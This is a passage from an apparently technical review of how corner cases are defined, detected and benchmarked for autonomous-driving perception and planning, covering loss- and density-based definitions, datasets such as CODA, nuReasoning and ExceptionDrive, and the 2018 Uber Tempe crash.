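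Heidecker and his co-authors illustrate the choice with an artificial problem that has two classes and two input features. Without weights, the expected loss was high all along the boundary between the classes, where they say many of the samples "are not corner cases", and low for some distant samples that they considered important. They then added a weight function that raised the loss in the important region. The weights therefore expressed a view they held before applying the formula about which samples should count.

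A year earlier, Heidecker had also helped to build a more concrete set of weights. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, adapted the usual score for semantic segmentation, intersection over union (IoU). For the class "person", the ordinary score uses the number of correctly labelled person pixels (TP), pixels wrongly labelled as person (FP) and missed person pixels (FN):

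IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The adapted score multiplies every wrong pixel by a weight. Correct pixels keep a weight of 1 because they pose no risk. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the network misses 200 of them, the ordinary score is 0.8. Giving the missed pixels a weight of 3 lowers the score to 800 / (800 + 600) = 0.57, while a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.89.

Five criteria determine the weight of a pixel:

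| Criterion | Raises the weight of errors |
|---|---|
| Crowding | In areas with many pedestrians and riders |
| Uncertainty | Where the network's highest class probability is low |
| Unusual place | Where training images seldom showed the predicted class |
| Time to collision | Close to the car |
| Cost of the confusion | That could injure someone, such as labelling a person as road |

Breitenstein and colleagues assume a speed of 50 km/h and a reaction time of 2.5 seconds for the time to collision, which gives a critical distance of up to 60 metres. The car covers about 35 of those metres before it starts braking. They base the costs on a medical scale of injury severity and the money that accidents of each severity cost, and note that no generally accepted list of such costs exists.

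The uncertainty criterion is questionable for safety. It gives almost no weight to an error the network makes with 99% confidence, even though the rest of the car's software has little basis for rejecting a confident answer.

To test the score, the researchers altered a network's output so that part of a nearby person was labeled "road". The ordinary score, averaged over all classes, was 60.7%, close to the network's 61.5% on an average image. The adapted score was 56.0%, which makes the image stand out more. But the researchers don't report the adapted score before the alteration, so it is unclear how much of the gap the mislabeling caused.

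They also picked three Cityscapes images for each of six types of corner case:

| Type | Ordinary score | Adapted score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Physical | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Domain | 54.1% | 49.0% |
| Object | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Scene, collective | 78.0% | 75.7% |
| Scene, contextual | 76.2% | 74.9% |

Breitenstein and colleagues conclude that domain shifts and collective anomalies matter most for their network because the adapted score falls furthest there, but three images are too few to establish this ranking. The object row is also a problem because the Cityscapes benchmark excludes unlisted objects such as animals, so a network that mislabels a dog probably loses no points for the dog itself under either score.

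### Scoring without labels

The adapted score needs labelled images, so it can't run in a moving car. Heidecker, El-Khateeb and colleagues (2024), in *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation*, tried to find corner cases from the model's uncertainty alone. They ran an instance segmentation network ten times on each image with Monte Carlo dropout and measured how much each object's class, box and outline varied. A second program used these measurements to sort the detected objects into five groups: good detections, false detections, and three kinds of corner case (wrong position, wrong class, or both).

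The sorting reached an F1 score of 0.5, where 1 is perfect. It often confused corner cases with false detections, partly because the line between them is arbitrary. A box whose IoU with the true box is 0.11 counts as a corner case, but at 0.09 it would count as a false detection.

The method also can't find objects that the network misses, since there is nothing to compare between runs. In the driving dataset NuImages, the network detected 17,223 objects that counted as corner cases and missed 18,542 others. The loss definition has the same gap when it relies on the model's own probabilities, because the expected loss is low wherever the network confidently predicts that there is no object.

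The detector was still useful for choosing training data. The researchers divided the NuImages training images into four parts and trained on the first. In each later round, they added only images in which the detector had found at least one corner case. The final network used about 10% fewer images than one trained on the full set and performed better. The reduction was small because almost every image contained a corner case. A relevance weight could reduce the selection further, but the researchers left that to future work.

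### Low probability under the training data

The density definition doesn't use the model's errors at all. A sensor turns a real scene into a recording x, which has a correct label y. According to Schmidt and colleagues, the recording is a corner case if and only if the pair has almost no probability under the training data D:

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

They distinguish two types:

| | Probability of the label | Probability of the whole image | Example for a model trained on Cityscapes |
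|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | About 0 | Above 0 | A bear on a sunny city street |
| Co-variate | Above 0 | About 0 | A foggy street with only cars and people |

In a semantic corner case, the part of the image showing the new object must also have a probability of about 0, while the image as a whole still looks familiar. A bear in fog belongs to both types.

Under the low-density definition, a corner case stops being one when developers add similar recordings to the training data, so they know what to collect. But the definition doesn't specify how many recordings are enough, and a model trained on five foggy images may still fail in fog.

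The formula also can't be taken literally, because the probability of any exact photograph is practically zero. No two street scenes have identical pixels, and an image's semantic segmentation label, a map of classes, is almost as unlikely to repeat. Applying the definition requires deciding which images count as similar.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that their two types can describe the older categories:

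| Older level | Type under the density definition |
|---|---|
| Pixel | Co-variate |
| Domain | Co-variate |
| Object | Semantic |
| Scene | Semantic if the model depends on where objects usually appear, otherwise no corner case |
| Scenario | Partly covered |

The domain and object levels fit the co-variate and semantic types well. A single dead pixel is harder to place because it doesn't affect the entire recording, as co-variate corner cases are supposed to, or add new content, as semantic ones do. A demonstration is also hard to place because every person in it has a familiar label and the street looks normal, so only the number of people is unusual. Schmidt and colleagues assign the scene level to semantic corner cases in their text but mark both types in their comparison table.

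At the scenario level, the two types don't cover familiar dangers or hidden road users. The definition also omits most of the method layer. For example, if a network turns towards the guardrail because an image is very slightly darker, that image may be almost identical to one in the training data.

### Five shifted datasets

Schmidt and colleagues detect co-variate corner cases by comparing the averaged network features of a new image with those of the Cityscapes training images. They tried two ways to estimate how densely the training images cluster around the new one. One measures the distance to the 50th nearest training image. The other uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the training images as overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to calculate the density at the new image.

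Both methods had an AUROC close to 100% on every shifted dataset except the foggy one. The false-alarm rates show this difference more clearly. They give the share of ordinary images that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unusual ones:

| Unusual images | Mixture model | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Bad weather and night (ACDC) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Another car's recordings (A2D2) | 0.6% | 0.9% |
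| Streets in India | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Cityscapes with rain | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| Cityscapes with fog | 64.1% | 62.0% |

A detector that flags nearly two-thirds of ordinary images is of no use in a moving car. The foggy dataset combines three densities of fog, so the researchers also tested each one separately. They compared the results with the mean IoU, the usual segmentation score, of two networks designed to notice unknown objects, U3HS and Prior2Former:

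| Visibility in the added fog | False alarms | Prior2Former's segmentation score | U3HS's segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 600 m | 84.3% | 75.8% | 58.8% |
| About 300 m | 44.8% | 73.6% | 56.2% |
| About 150 m | 7.0% | 68.5% | 51.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues report absolute correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between how well the detector worked and how well the networks segmented the images. They argue from this that the fog the detector misses is mostly harmless.

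The direction of the correlations is plausible, but each one rests on three points. Three points that rise together, even unevenly, usually have a high correlation. If the two variables were unrelated, three points would still produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.99, the highest reported, about one time in ten. A test with ten fog densities would be more convincing.

The researchers did use more steps for sensor noise, testing 50 intensities, and the detector improved almost steadily as the noise grew. However, they didn't measure whether the noise made segmentation worse, so this result reflects how visible the noise is, not the harm it does.

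### Lost cargo in fog

An unknown object can appear in unfamiliar weather. To test the combination, Schmidt and colleagues added the same three densities of fog to Lost and Found, the dataset of small obstacles on the road, and kept its labels. Both networks had to mark the obstacles by their uncertainty, while the mixture model had to recognise the fog:

| | No fog | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
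| Average precision for obstacles, U3HS | 55.8% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Average precision for obstacles, Prior2Former | 66.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| False alarms for obstacles, U3HS | 26.1% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| False alarms for obstacles, Prior2Former | 16.8% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| AUROC for recognising the fog | | 60.5% | 70.3% | 88.2% |

Prior2Former coped well and even became slightly more precise in fog, possibly because fog hides distant objects that would otherwise cause false alarms. Schmidt and colleagues don't investigate this explanation.

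U3HS did worse, with its false-alarm rate rising from 26% to 45% in the lightest fog. The fog detector barely detected this fog, and its AUROC of 60.5% was close to chance. The rise in false alarms weakens the conclusion that light fog hardly matters. Light fog had little effect on the labelling of familiar objects, but it made finding unknown obstacles much harder for one of the two networks. Whether a corner case is serious therefore depends on the task as well as on the fog.

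### Does the density definition avoid arbitrary choices?

Schmidt and colleagues object that relevance weights are ambiguous and that the resulting score depends on a particular model. They say their own definition needs no manual specification. The objection is fair, because a company could lower the weights until most of its corner cases no longer counted. But somebody has to decide that a person matters more than a hedge, and if a company publishes its weights, a regulator can dispute them or require others.

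The density definition also involves a choice, though a less visible one, of how to describe the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that whether a point has low density depends on this choice. Suppose the average brightness x of the training images runs from 0 to 1 with a density of 2x, so that bright images are more common. A dark image at x = 0.1 has a density of 0.2 and a bright one at x = 0.9 has a density of 1.8, so the dark image looks nine times as unusual.

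Now record z = x² instead. Nothing is lost, because x is the square root of z. To convert a density, one divides it by the rate at which the new quantity changes with the old one, which here is 2x:

p(z) = 2x / 2x = 1

In the new description, all images have the same density, so the dark one is no longer unusual. Le Lan and Dinh prove that such a description exists for practically any distribution, and that another can reverse the ranking by density. Knowing the density perfectly would not solve this problem.

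Schmidt and colleagues measure density in the features of a segmentation network, which is sensible because those features capture what a street looks like. But the same image could be a corner case with one network's features and not with another's, so in practice the density definition also depends on a particular model. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such assumptions, much as developers must write down their weights under the loss definition.

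Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, would not classify this detector as measuring unfamiliar input. They divide the threats to a learned system into violations of the operational design domain, out-of-distribution inputs within that domain, and errors on familiar inputs. In their view, a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs should use only the input and other sensor data, because an alarm based on the network's internal features may be caused by a strange image or by the network misreading an ordinary one. In their own test, on cameras that locate a runway during landing, they used the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image. These measures avoid the ambiguity but are unlikely to reveal an unusual object such as a bear on the road.

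### Is a familiar situation safe?

The density definition doesn't account for danger, and it excludes mistakes on ordinary inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many mistakes this can miss by simulating a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using the known origin of each image. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of a classifier's errors, because the classifier had made them on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered, such as by blurring or brightening.

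The test used small pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers, so the percentages don't carry over to driving, but the principle that a network can fail on familiar inputs does. One of the networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on.

Schmidt and colleagues' distinction between perception gaps and dangers that call for careful driving doesn't help here, because a network that overlooks an ordinary pedestrian has failed at perception. When their detector performed poorly on fog, they judged how much this mattered by the drop in segmentation quality, which is a measure of loss.

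The density definition has a clear advantage when a network is confidently wrong about something new. Suppose a network labels a sofa as road with 99% confidence. The loss definition misses the sofa when it uses the network's own probabilities, because the expected loss is low. A good density detector can flag the sofa without relying on that confidence, and before the car makes a mistake. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this kind of detection vital but only one part of monitoring, which should also cover the sensors, data flow and the model's outputs.

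### Four inputs under both definitions

One car can illustrate both definitions. Its model learned only from dry-weather data, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and the threshold is 1. Errors have a weight of 10 for objects in front of the car and 0.1 for objects well away from the road.

1. The plastic giraffe stands on its lawn. The model has never seen one and gives its best answer a probability of 50%.
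2. It rains for the first time. The model recognises the pedestrian ahead with a probability of 98%.
3. A pedestrian in dark clothes crosses at dusk, a common sight in the training data. The model gives "post" 55% and "person" 45%, and answers "post".
4. The same pedestrian crosses on another evening. This time the model gives "post" 99%.

| Input | Weighted expected loss | Corner case by loss? | Corner case by density? |
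|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 0.1 · 0.50 = 0.05 | No | Yes, semantic |
| Rain | 10 · 0.02 = 0.2 | No | Yes, co-variate |
| Pedestrian, model unsure | 10 · 0.45 = 4.5 | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian, model sure | 10 · 0.01 = 0.1 | No | No |

The two definitions classify the first three inputs differently. An engineer who wants to know what the training data lack would choose the giraffe and the rain, and one who wants to prevent the next accident would choose the dusk input, where the model is uncertain. Low density makes the rain a corner case only if rain belongs to the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues exclude fog and rain from the domain of their runway system, so an aircraft in rain would violate its operating conditions, and a simple rule could detect that without estimating density.

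While the car is driving, both definitions miss the fourth input, the most dangerous of the four. Engineers with labelled recordings can see that the model wrongly answered "post", which gives a weighted loss of 10 · 1 = 10. But the formula uses the loss of the best possible answer, not of the model's answer. Under the true probabilities the best answer is "person", with a loss of 0, so the pedestrian still isn't a corner case. Heidecker and his co-authors also describe corner cases in testing more loosely, as relevant inputs on which the model has a high loss, and this description covers the pedestrian. The density definition misses the pedestrian even with a label, because the input is still common in the training data.

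## How datasets and benchmarks choose their corner cases

The loss and density formulas can score any input, but a team building a dataset needs a rule for which clips to keep. Teams have based such rules on how rare a situation is, how dangerous it is, how the recorded car reacted, or whether a model failed. The choice affects what a benchmark score means, because a model can do well on rare clips and badly on dangerous ones.

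### Risk and novelty in CODA

*CODA* tests whether a detector finds unusual objects in still images. Each object must be both a risk and novel. It is a risk if it blocks, or is about to block, the car's possible path. It is novel if it belongs to none of six common classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle) or is an unusual example of one of them.

The dataset has 1,500 images with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs and pushchairs. Cones, barriers and similar objects make up the majority. Most of the images come from ONCE, a collection of a million scenes from Chinese cities. To avoid examining all of them by hand, the researchers wrote a program that works in three steps:

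1. It removes the LiDAR points on the ground and groups the remaining points into objects.
2. It drops objects that a segmentation network labels as background, such as road, buildings or vegetation.
3. It drops objects that a detector for common classes recognises.

About 10% of the scenes were left. Annotators kept 1,057 of them, roughly one in every hundred they examined.

The program doesn't quite follow the two tests. A tree lying across the lane is a risk, but step 2 discards it if the network correctly labels it as vegetation. Annotators could add objects the program missed, but only in scenes already selected. Step 3 also keeps an ordinary car in the pool if the detector overlooks it, so novelty depends partly on a model's failures. The researchers wanted to keep these hard cases.

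They measured average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for the position of the box. These detectors had learned from BDD100K, a large driving dataset:

| Detector | Recall on BDD100K | Recall on CODA | CODA, common classes | CODA, novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 9.7% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 41.4% | 10.4% | 25.7% | 6.9% |
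| Sparse R-CNN | 40.2% | 9.8% | 27.4% | 8.0% |

No detector in the main comparison exceeded 12.8% recall. Low recall on novel classes is unsurprising for detectors with a fixed list of classes. Two other detectors that received one labelled example of each of the 34 classes still had recall below 7%.

When the researchers used the selection program as a detector, it found 44.9% of the large unusual objects in the KITTI images, which they had chosen without the program. A standard image detector found 8.3%. The program uses LiDAR, so it can detect an object without identifying it.

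The 12.8% figure is for detectors from 2022 and doesn't measure how well a current model that can describe objects outside a fixed list would do. The datasets from 2025 and 2026 also test whether a model plans a sensible path.

### Rarity in WOD-E2E and KITScenes LongTail

Waymo's WOD-E2E selects driving events that are both rare and challenging. Xu and colleagues describe a search that kept about one mile in 3,000. The resulting dataset covers 12 US cities and, according to *nuReasoning*, contains 22.3 hours of driving. Its categories include construction zones, debris on the road and special vehicles.

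When *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* appeared, WOD-E2E provided camera images only for the current moment, which limited what it could test. These images can show a construction zone, but not how sharply the car ahead is braking.

Under the 80% rule of KITScenes LongTail, night driving is in the tail only because daytime driving alone passes the threshold in nuScenes. If daytime driving made up only 75% of the recordings, night driving would be needed to reach 80% and would count as common.

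The same rule puts overtaking in the tail, because driving straight and ordinary turns account for about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes. KITScenes LongTail also includes overtaking and lane changes above 100 km/h, since the top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h. But nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore, while KITScenes LongTail was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, where overtaking a lorry at 110 km/h on the motorway is routine. The rule therefore partly measures what nuScenes lacks.

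The team considered more than frequency when selecting scenarios. It planned routes to include many construction zones and filtered two years of recordings for bad weather, road closures and accidents. It also added ordinary driving at junctions, because a junction offers several possible paths and tests whether a model follows instructions. The dataset has 1,000 scenarios of nine seconds each, with 500 for training, 100 for validation and 400 for testing.

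A planned path gets up to 10 points, depending on which reference path it most resembles:

| Reference path | Points |
|---|---|
| What the expert driver did | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaving the road without a crash | 1 |
| A crash | 0 |

Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points, and a path that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 before those deductions. On average, UniAD scored 3.29 and Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06. The typical plan was therefore safe but did not carry out the instruction well. These averages cover all scenario types, so they don't show whether snow is harder than a road closure.

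### The car's reaction in nuReasoning

The team behind *nuReasoning* began with driving logs that engineers at Motional, a self-driving company, had already filtered. It cut them into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that can interpret video, then rated the clips:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Routine driving |
| 3–4 | Something unusual that doesn't affect the car |
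| 5–6 | A clear reaction, such as slowing or yielding |
| 7–8 | A reaction to increased risk, such as strong braking |
| 9–10 | A very rare event, such as an imminent collision |

Human experts reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and accepted 81.72% of them. They then found the moment when the car had to decide and cut a new clip from ten seconds before to ten seconds after it. The dataset contains 20,000 such clips from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. Of these, 81.3% are rated 5 or 6, and only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, are rated 9 or 10. Most of this long-tail dataset therefore shows cars making moderate adjustments rather than narrowly avoiding crashes.

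The 13 categories include vulnerable road users, animals, debris, emergency vehicles and limited visibility. Work zones make up a large share. When the researchers limited them to 20% of the training data, their planner's score fell from 73.1 to 68.1 out of 100. Work zones may be very useful for training, but the limit also reduced the amount of training data, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

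The planning score rewards progress, comfort and similarity to what the recorded car did. It falls to zero if the planner is at fault in a collision with another road user or its path leaves the road. A planner trained on NAVSIM, a benchmark of more ordinary driving, scored 52.6 on nuReasoning, while the same design trained on nuReasoning scored 65.0. On NAVSIM, the best planner trained on nuReasoning scored 72.7, while one trained on NAVSIM scored 82.0. Training on long-tail clips therefore does not replace training on ordinary driving, although differences in sensors and test procedures may also have contributed to these gaps.

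The recorded car's behaviour also influences the labels. Gemini writes an explanation of each decision under instructions to treat the path the car took as the truth. If the images seem to contradict that path, Gemini has to interpret the scene so that the path makes sense, so its explanation might justify a mistake the car made. Experts review every explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that hindsight can still bias the labels.

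### Adding the hazard in ExceptionDrive

Instead of searching for corner cases as the other teams do, *ExceptionDrive* uses an image editor to add hazards to real nuScenes scenes, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. It pairs each edited scene with the original and gives the planner the same navigation command and history for both, so any change in the planned path should come from the hazard.

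Combining 21 tasks from six families with 850 scenes gave 17,850 task-scene pairs. A vision-language model selected 3,446 of them as suitable, for example because the scene had room for the hazard. After editing and an automated quality check, 3,181 pairs remained. People inspected 168 of these and rejected five, which suggests that roughly 95 of the 3,181 are flawed.

The recorded driver's path may run through the new hazard, so planners can't be scored against it. Instead, each pair has a hazard region and a required clearance. The unsafe rate is the share of altered scenes in which the car's planned path enters the region. The clearance score gives each scene 0 points if the path enters the region, 1 if it keeps the required distance, and a fraction if it passes too close. Suppose the required distance is 2 metres. If a planner enters the region in two scenes, passes at 1 metre in a third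 and at 3 metres in a fourth, its unsafe rate is 50% and its clearance score is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 37.5%.

ST-P3 (2022), the best of seven planners, had an unsafe rate of 78.1% and a clearance score of 21.0%. DrivoR (2026), the worst, entered the hazard region in 92.1% of scenes, so newer planners did not necessarily do better.

These results are very poor, but the main tables lack a useful baseline. The researchers could have counted how often the path planned for the original scene would have entered the same region. The difference would show how many collisions a planner avoided by reacting to the hazard. They report only the average change in the path, 1.25 to 2.20 metres, but a path can change a lot in the wrong direction.

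### Which rule keeps which clip

Applying three of the selection rules to the same recordings gives different datasets:

| Clip | KITScenes LongTail | CODA | nuReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road on a clear night | Yes | No | No |
| Overtaking a lorry at 110 km/h | Yes | No | No |
| A child steps off the kerb by day, and the car brakes | Only if hand-picked | No | Yes |
| A dog stands in the lane, and the car brakes | Only if hand-picked | Yes | Yes |
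| A dog stands in the lane, and the car drives past without reacting | Only if hand-picked | Yes | No |
| A detector misses an ordinary car ahead, but the recorded driver follows it normally | No | Possibly | No |

CODA's rule is closest to the 2019 definition because it requires a relevant object in a relevant place, but it replaces unpredictability with novelty. The researchers say they adopted Breitenstein and colleagues' definition of object-level corner cases.

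The frequency rule in KITScenes LongTail resembles the density definition, with nuScenes as the training data, but it is much looser. Night scenes make up about 12% of nuScenes, while Schmidt and colleagues require a probability close to zero. For a model trained on nuScenes, an ordinary night scene would probably not be a corner case under their definition.

The nuReasoning rule is a relevance-based definition, since an unusual object counts only if it matters to the car. ExceptionDrive also uses relevance, but defines it as danger at a particular place, whether or not such hazards are rare. WOD-E2E looks for situations that are both rare and challenging, which is closest to Koopman, Kane and Black's edge case, a rare situation that needs special design attention.

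None of the five selects cases only by a model's failure, the way Kowol and colleagues did with their simulator takeovers. That rule would suit a company improving one system, but it would make a poor public benchmark because the clips would be hardest for models that resemble the one used to select them, and would become less useful as models improved. CODA's filter may have a small effect of this kind. One detector's recall was 10.2% on the images from ONCE, which went through the filter, and 12.8% on the whole dataset. The ONCE images also come from a different country than the rest, so the filter may not explain the gap.

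### The combinations that testers want

Testers still want more diverse corner cases. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* surveyed 100 people, 59 of them from research institutes. Among responses to its follow-up questions, 58.9% named a lack of diverse corner cases, the most common problem. The gap between simulation and real roads came second with 50.7%.

The percentages fit 43 and 37 out of 73 responses. Only 27 people took part in the follow-up, so some must have answered more than one question, and 58.9% is a share of answers, not people. Of the 43 answers, 23 came from industry and 20 from research institutes. The complaint came mainly from people who test perception modules or end-to-end systems.

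Some corner cases are combinations, such as pedestrians suddenly crossing in a blizzard. Datasets that sort clips by a single unusual feature can easily miss these. KITScenes LongTail includes heavy rain at night and construction zones at night in a group of specially selected scenarios, and a nuReasoning clip can have several category labels. ExceptionDrive could add a hazard to a scene that is already difficult, but it can't add a blizzard too, because its editing deliberately leaves the weather and light unchanged.

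### Does performance differ by category?

CODA separates common classes from novel ones, nuReasoning sorts its questions by the ability they test, and ExceptionDrive groups its results by the kind of planning problem. None organises its results by the sensor, content and temporal layers. Breitenstein and colleagues did so in their Cityscapes test, but with only three images per type.

ExceptionDrive does not use a taxonomy of objects or appearances because the same object can require different responses. A car may need to stop for a stopped vehicle that blocks its lane, yield if the vehicle is in a junction, or steer around it if there is space. Hazards that look very different can also require the same response.

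They report clearance scores by family for four planners. The last row is the simple average:

| Planner | Sudden emergence | Blocked lane | Narrow gap | Signals and rules | Junction conflict | Road surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 20.0% | 19.9% | 17.5% | 22.9% | 24.8% | 21.2% |
| Impromptu VLA | 19.6% | 20.3% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| AutoVLA | 9.9% | 12.9% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
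| DrivoR | 4.3% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 8.3% |
| Average | 13.5% | 14.4% | 12.6% | 14.6% | 14.1% | 14.7% |

ST-P3 and DrivoR score lowest on narrow gaps, Impromptu VLA on junction conflicts and AutoVLA on road surfaces. The planner affects the score much more than the family does. On signals and rules, for example, ST-P3 scores about four times as high as DrivoR. That family has only about 115 pairs, so a score near 20% could easily be off by 4 points by chance.

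Sudden emergence averages only about one point lower than a damaged road surface, although the taxonomies' order of difficulty implies it should be much harder because it belongs to the scenario level. However, ExceptionDrive may not test events over time properly. It adds a pedestrian to the camera views of one moment but leaves the history unchanged, so the planner has no earlier movement to observe.

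The results of nuReasoning fit the order better. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model for images and text, on their dataset and tested it with different kinds of question:

| Question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the object relative to the car? (multiple choice) | 33.5% | 99.6% |
| How far away is it? | 10.0% | 74.9% |
| How fast is it moving? | 14.5% | 31.5% |
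| How long until its path conflicts with the car's? | 7.1% | 16.2% |
| Where will it be over the next five seconds? | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Scores improved most on questions about a single moment, while questions about movement and the future remained difficult. This split roughly matches the one between the object level and the scenario level. But predicted paths have a much stricter error limit than distances. A distance can be off by 1 metre plus 5% of the true value, which is 2 metres for an object 20 metres away, while a predicted path must stay within 1 metre of the real one on average over five seconds. Scores also stayed at 0% on some questions about the present, such as those asking for the image coordinates of the current lane.

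CODA shows that performance can vary greatly within one level of corner case. RetinaNet detected 27.5% of the objects from common classes and 9.7% of those from novel classes, although the dataset treats all of them as object-level corner cases.

Another result contradicts the order of difficulty. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that answers quickly in simple scenes and reasons step by step in complex ones. The planner chose the right action in 80.14% of 574 NAVSIM scenes. On long-tail clips from other datasets, it was less robust in low visibility and when it had to reason about traffic signs. Low visibility belongs to the physical or domain level, which is supposed to be near the easy end of the order.

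These findings are compatible with Breitenstein and colleagues' order, which ranks corner cases by how hard they are to detect, because a planner can fail after detecting one. KITScenes LongTail shows this in one example, where a model states that the right side of its lane is closed ahead and that it will slow down and steer slightly left. It then plans a path that goes straight on at the same speed.

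The researchers compared the stated and planned actions of ten models. Even the most consistent model carried out all its stated actions in only half of the scenarios. For eight of the ten, a path computed from the stated actions with a simple model of the car's motion scored better than the planned path. The other two, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, were the strongest planners, and their paths were usually better than their explanations. An engineer who classified the lane closure by level would record a scene-level corner case, but better detection of closures would not have corrected the path.

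## Do the categories separate real failures?

Crashes and recalls are a harder test of a taxonomy than benchmark clips, because nobody selected them to fit a category. A planner loses points in a benchmark if it reports a closed lane and then drives straight on, while in 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes on real freeways.

### Four tests

A scheme for sorting failures should ideally pass four tests:

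| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Overlap | Each failure fits only one category |
| Coverage | Every failure fits some category |
| Agreement | Different people put the same failure in the same category |
| Repair | The category tells an engineer what to fix |

A scheme can have no overlap between categories, complete coverage and perfect agreement between labelers, and still be useless. For example, a scheme whose only category is "something went wrong" meets all three criteria but doesn't help with repairs.

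Overlap between categories mainly matters for statistics. If 100 failures receive 150 labels, the categories' shares add up to 150%, and a company can make a layer look small by using it less often as a second label.

Measuring agreement requires a correction for luck. Suppose two people each put 70% of clips in the content layer, 20% in the temporal layer and 10% in the sensor layer. Even if they sorted at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the clips. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only the agreement beyond that:

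κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the two people agree on 77% of the clips and would agree on 54% by chance, κ = (0.77 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement.

No published study appears to have measured how well people agree when sorting corner cases into the sensor, content, temporal and method layers, or to have sorted a set of real crashes by them. Such a study could be small. *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, had three graduate students each sort 50 recorded failures and compared their labels with the benchmark's final ones. On average, the students matched 84.7% of the labels for the source of the risk, but only 67.3% for how the agent failed. These figures are for software agents and include matches that happened by chance. If driving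 is similar, people would agree less on the method layer, which describes how a model failed, than on the content layer, which describes what was on the road.

### Two fatal crashes in March 2018

Sorting real events also requires a rule for what the label describes. A strict rule assigns a layer to an event only if investigators or the company gave a cause that falls in that layer. The method layer needs a further restriction, because almost every failure on a strange scene is also a failure of the model. That layer applies only if the stated cause includes a gap in the model or its specification that the strange scene doesn't already explain.

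On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted to |
|---|---|---|
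| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stand still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stand still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stand still and drive along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stand still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stand still, partly in the car's path |
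| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman walking across the road, it discarded her earlier positions, so she appeared to be standing still. When the label stayed the same for a moment, it predicted she would travel with the traffic, as a car or cyclist would.

The car was travelling at 20 metres per second and was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the strongest that Uber allowed, it could have stopped in about 39 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had roughly 22 metres left and would have needed to brake at more than 8 metres per second squared to stop in time. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. After that, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed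 not to brake hard when doing so would reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it.

The NTSB named the distracted operator as the probable cause. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react.

At least three layers could apply. An annotator who sees only the video might choose the scene level of the content layer, because a familiar kind of road user is in an unusual place. The temporal layer fits because the software got the pedestrian's movement wrong. The method layer fits because the NTSB found that the design did not consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, which is a deployment-level gap between the specification and the real road. The temporal and method layers match the stated cause best, since people cross roads away from crosswalks everywhere. Neither layer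 covers the pause in braking or the operator.

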